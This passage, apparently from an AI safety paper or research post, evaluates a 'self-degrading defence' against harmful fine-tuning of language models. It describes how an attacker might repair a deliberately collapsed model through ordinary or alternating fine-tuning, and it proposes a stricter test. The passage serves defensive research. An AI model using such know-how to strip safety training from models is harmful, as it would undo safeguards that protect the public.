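A self-degrading defence is weak if lost capability is easy to recover. An attacker whose copy has collapsed can try to repair it with ordinary fine-tuning, just as a user could with a model damaged by a safeguard. The defence lasts only if that repair fails or also restores the safe behaviour. Hossain and colleagues also found that SDD had little effect at its published learning rate, so the collapse may happen only under narrow conditions. A convincing test would let the attacker alternate between harmful and harmless data, and would give an undefended model the same training.
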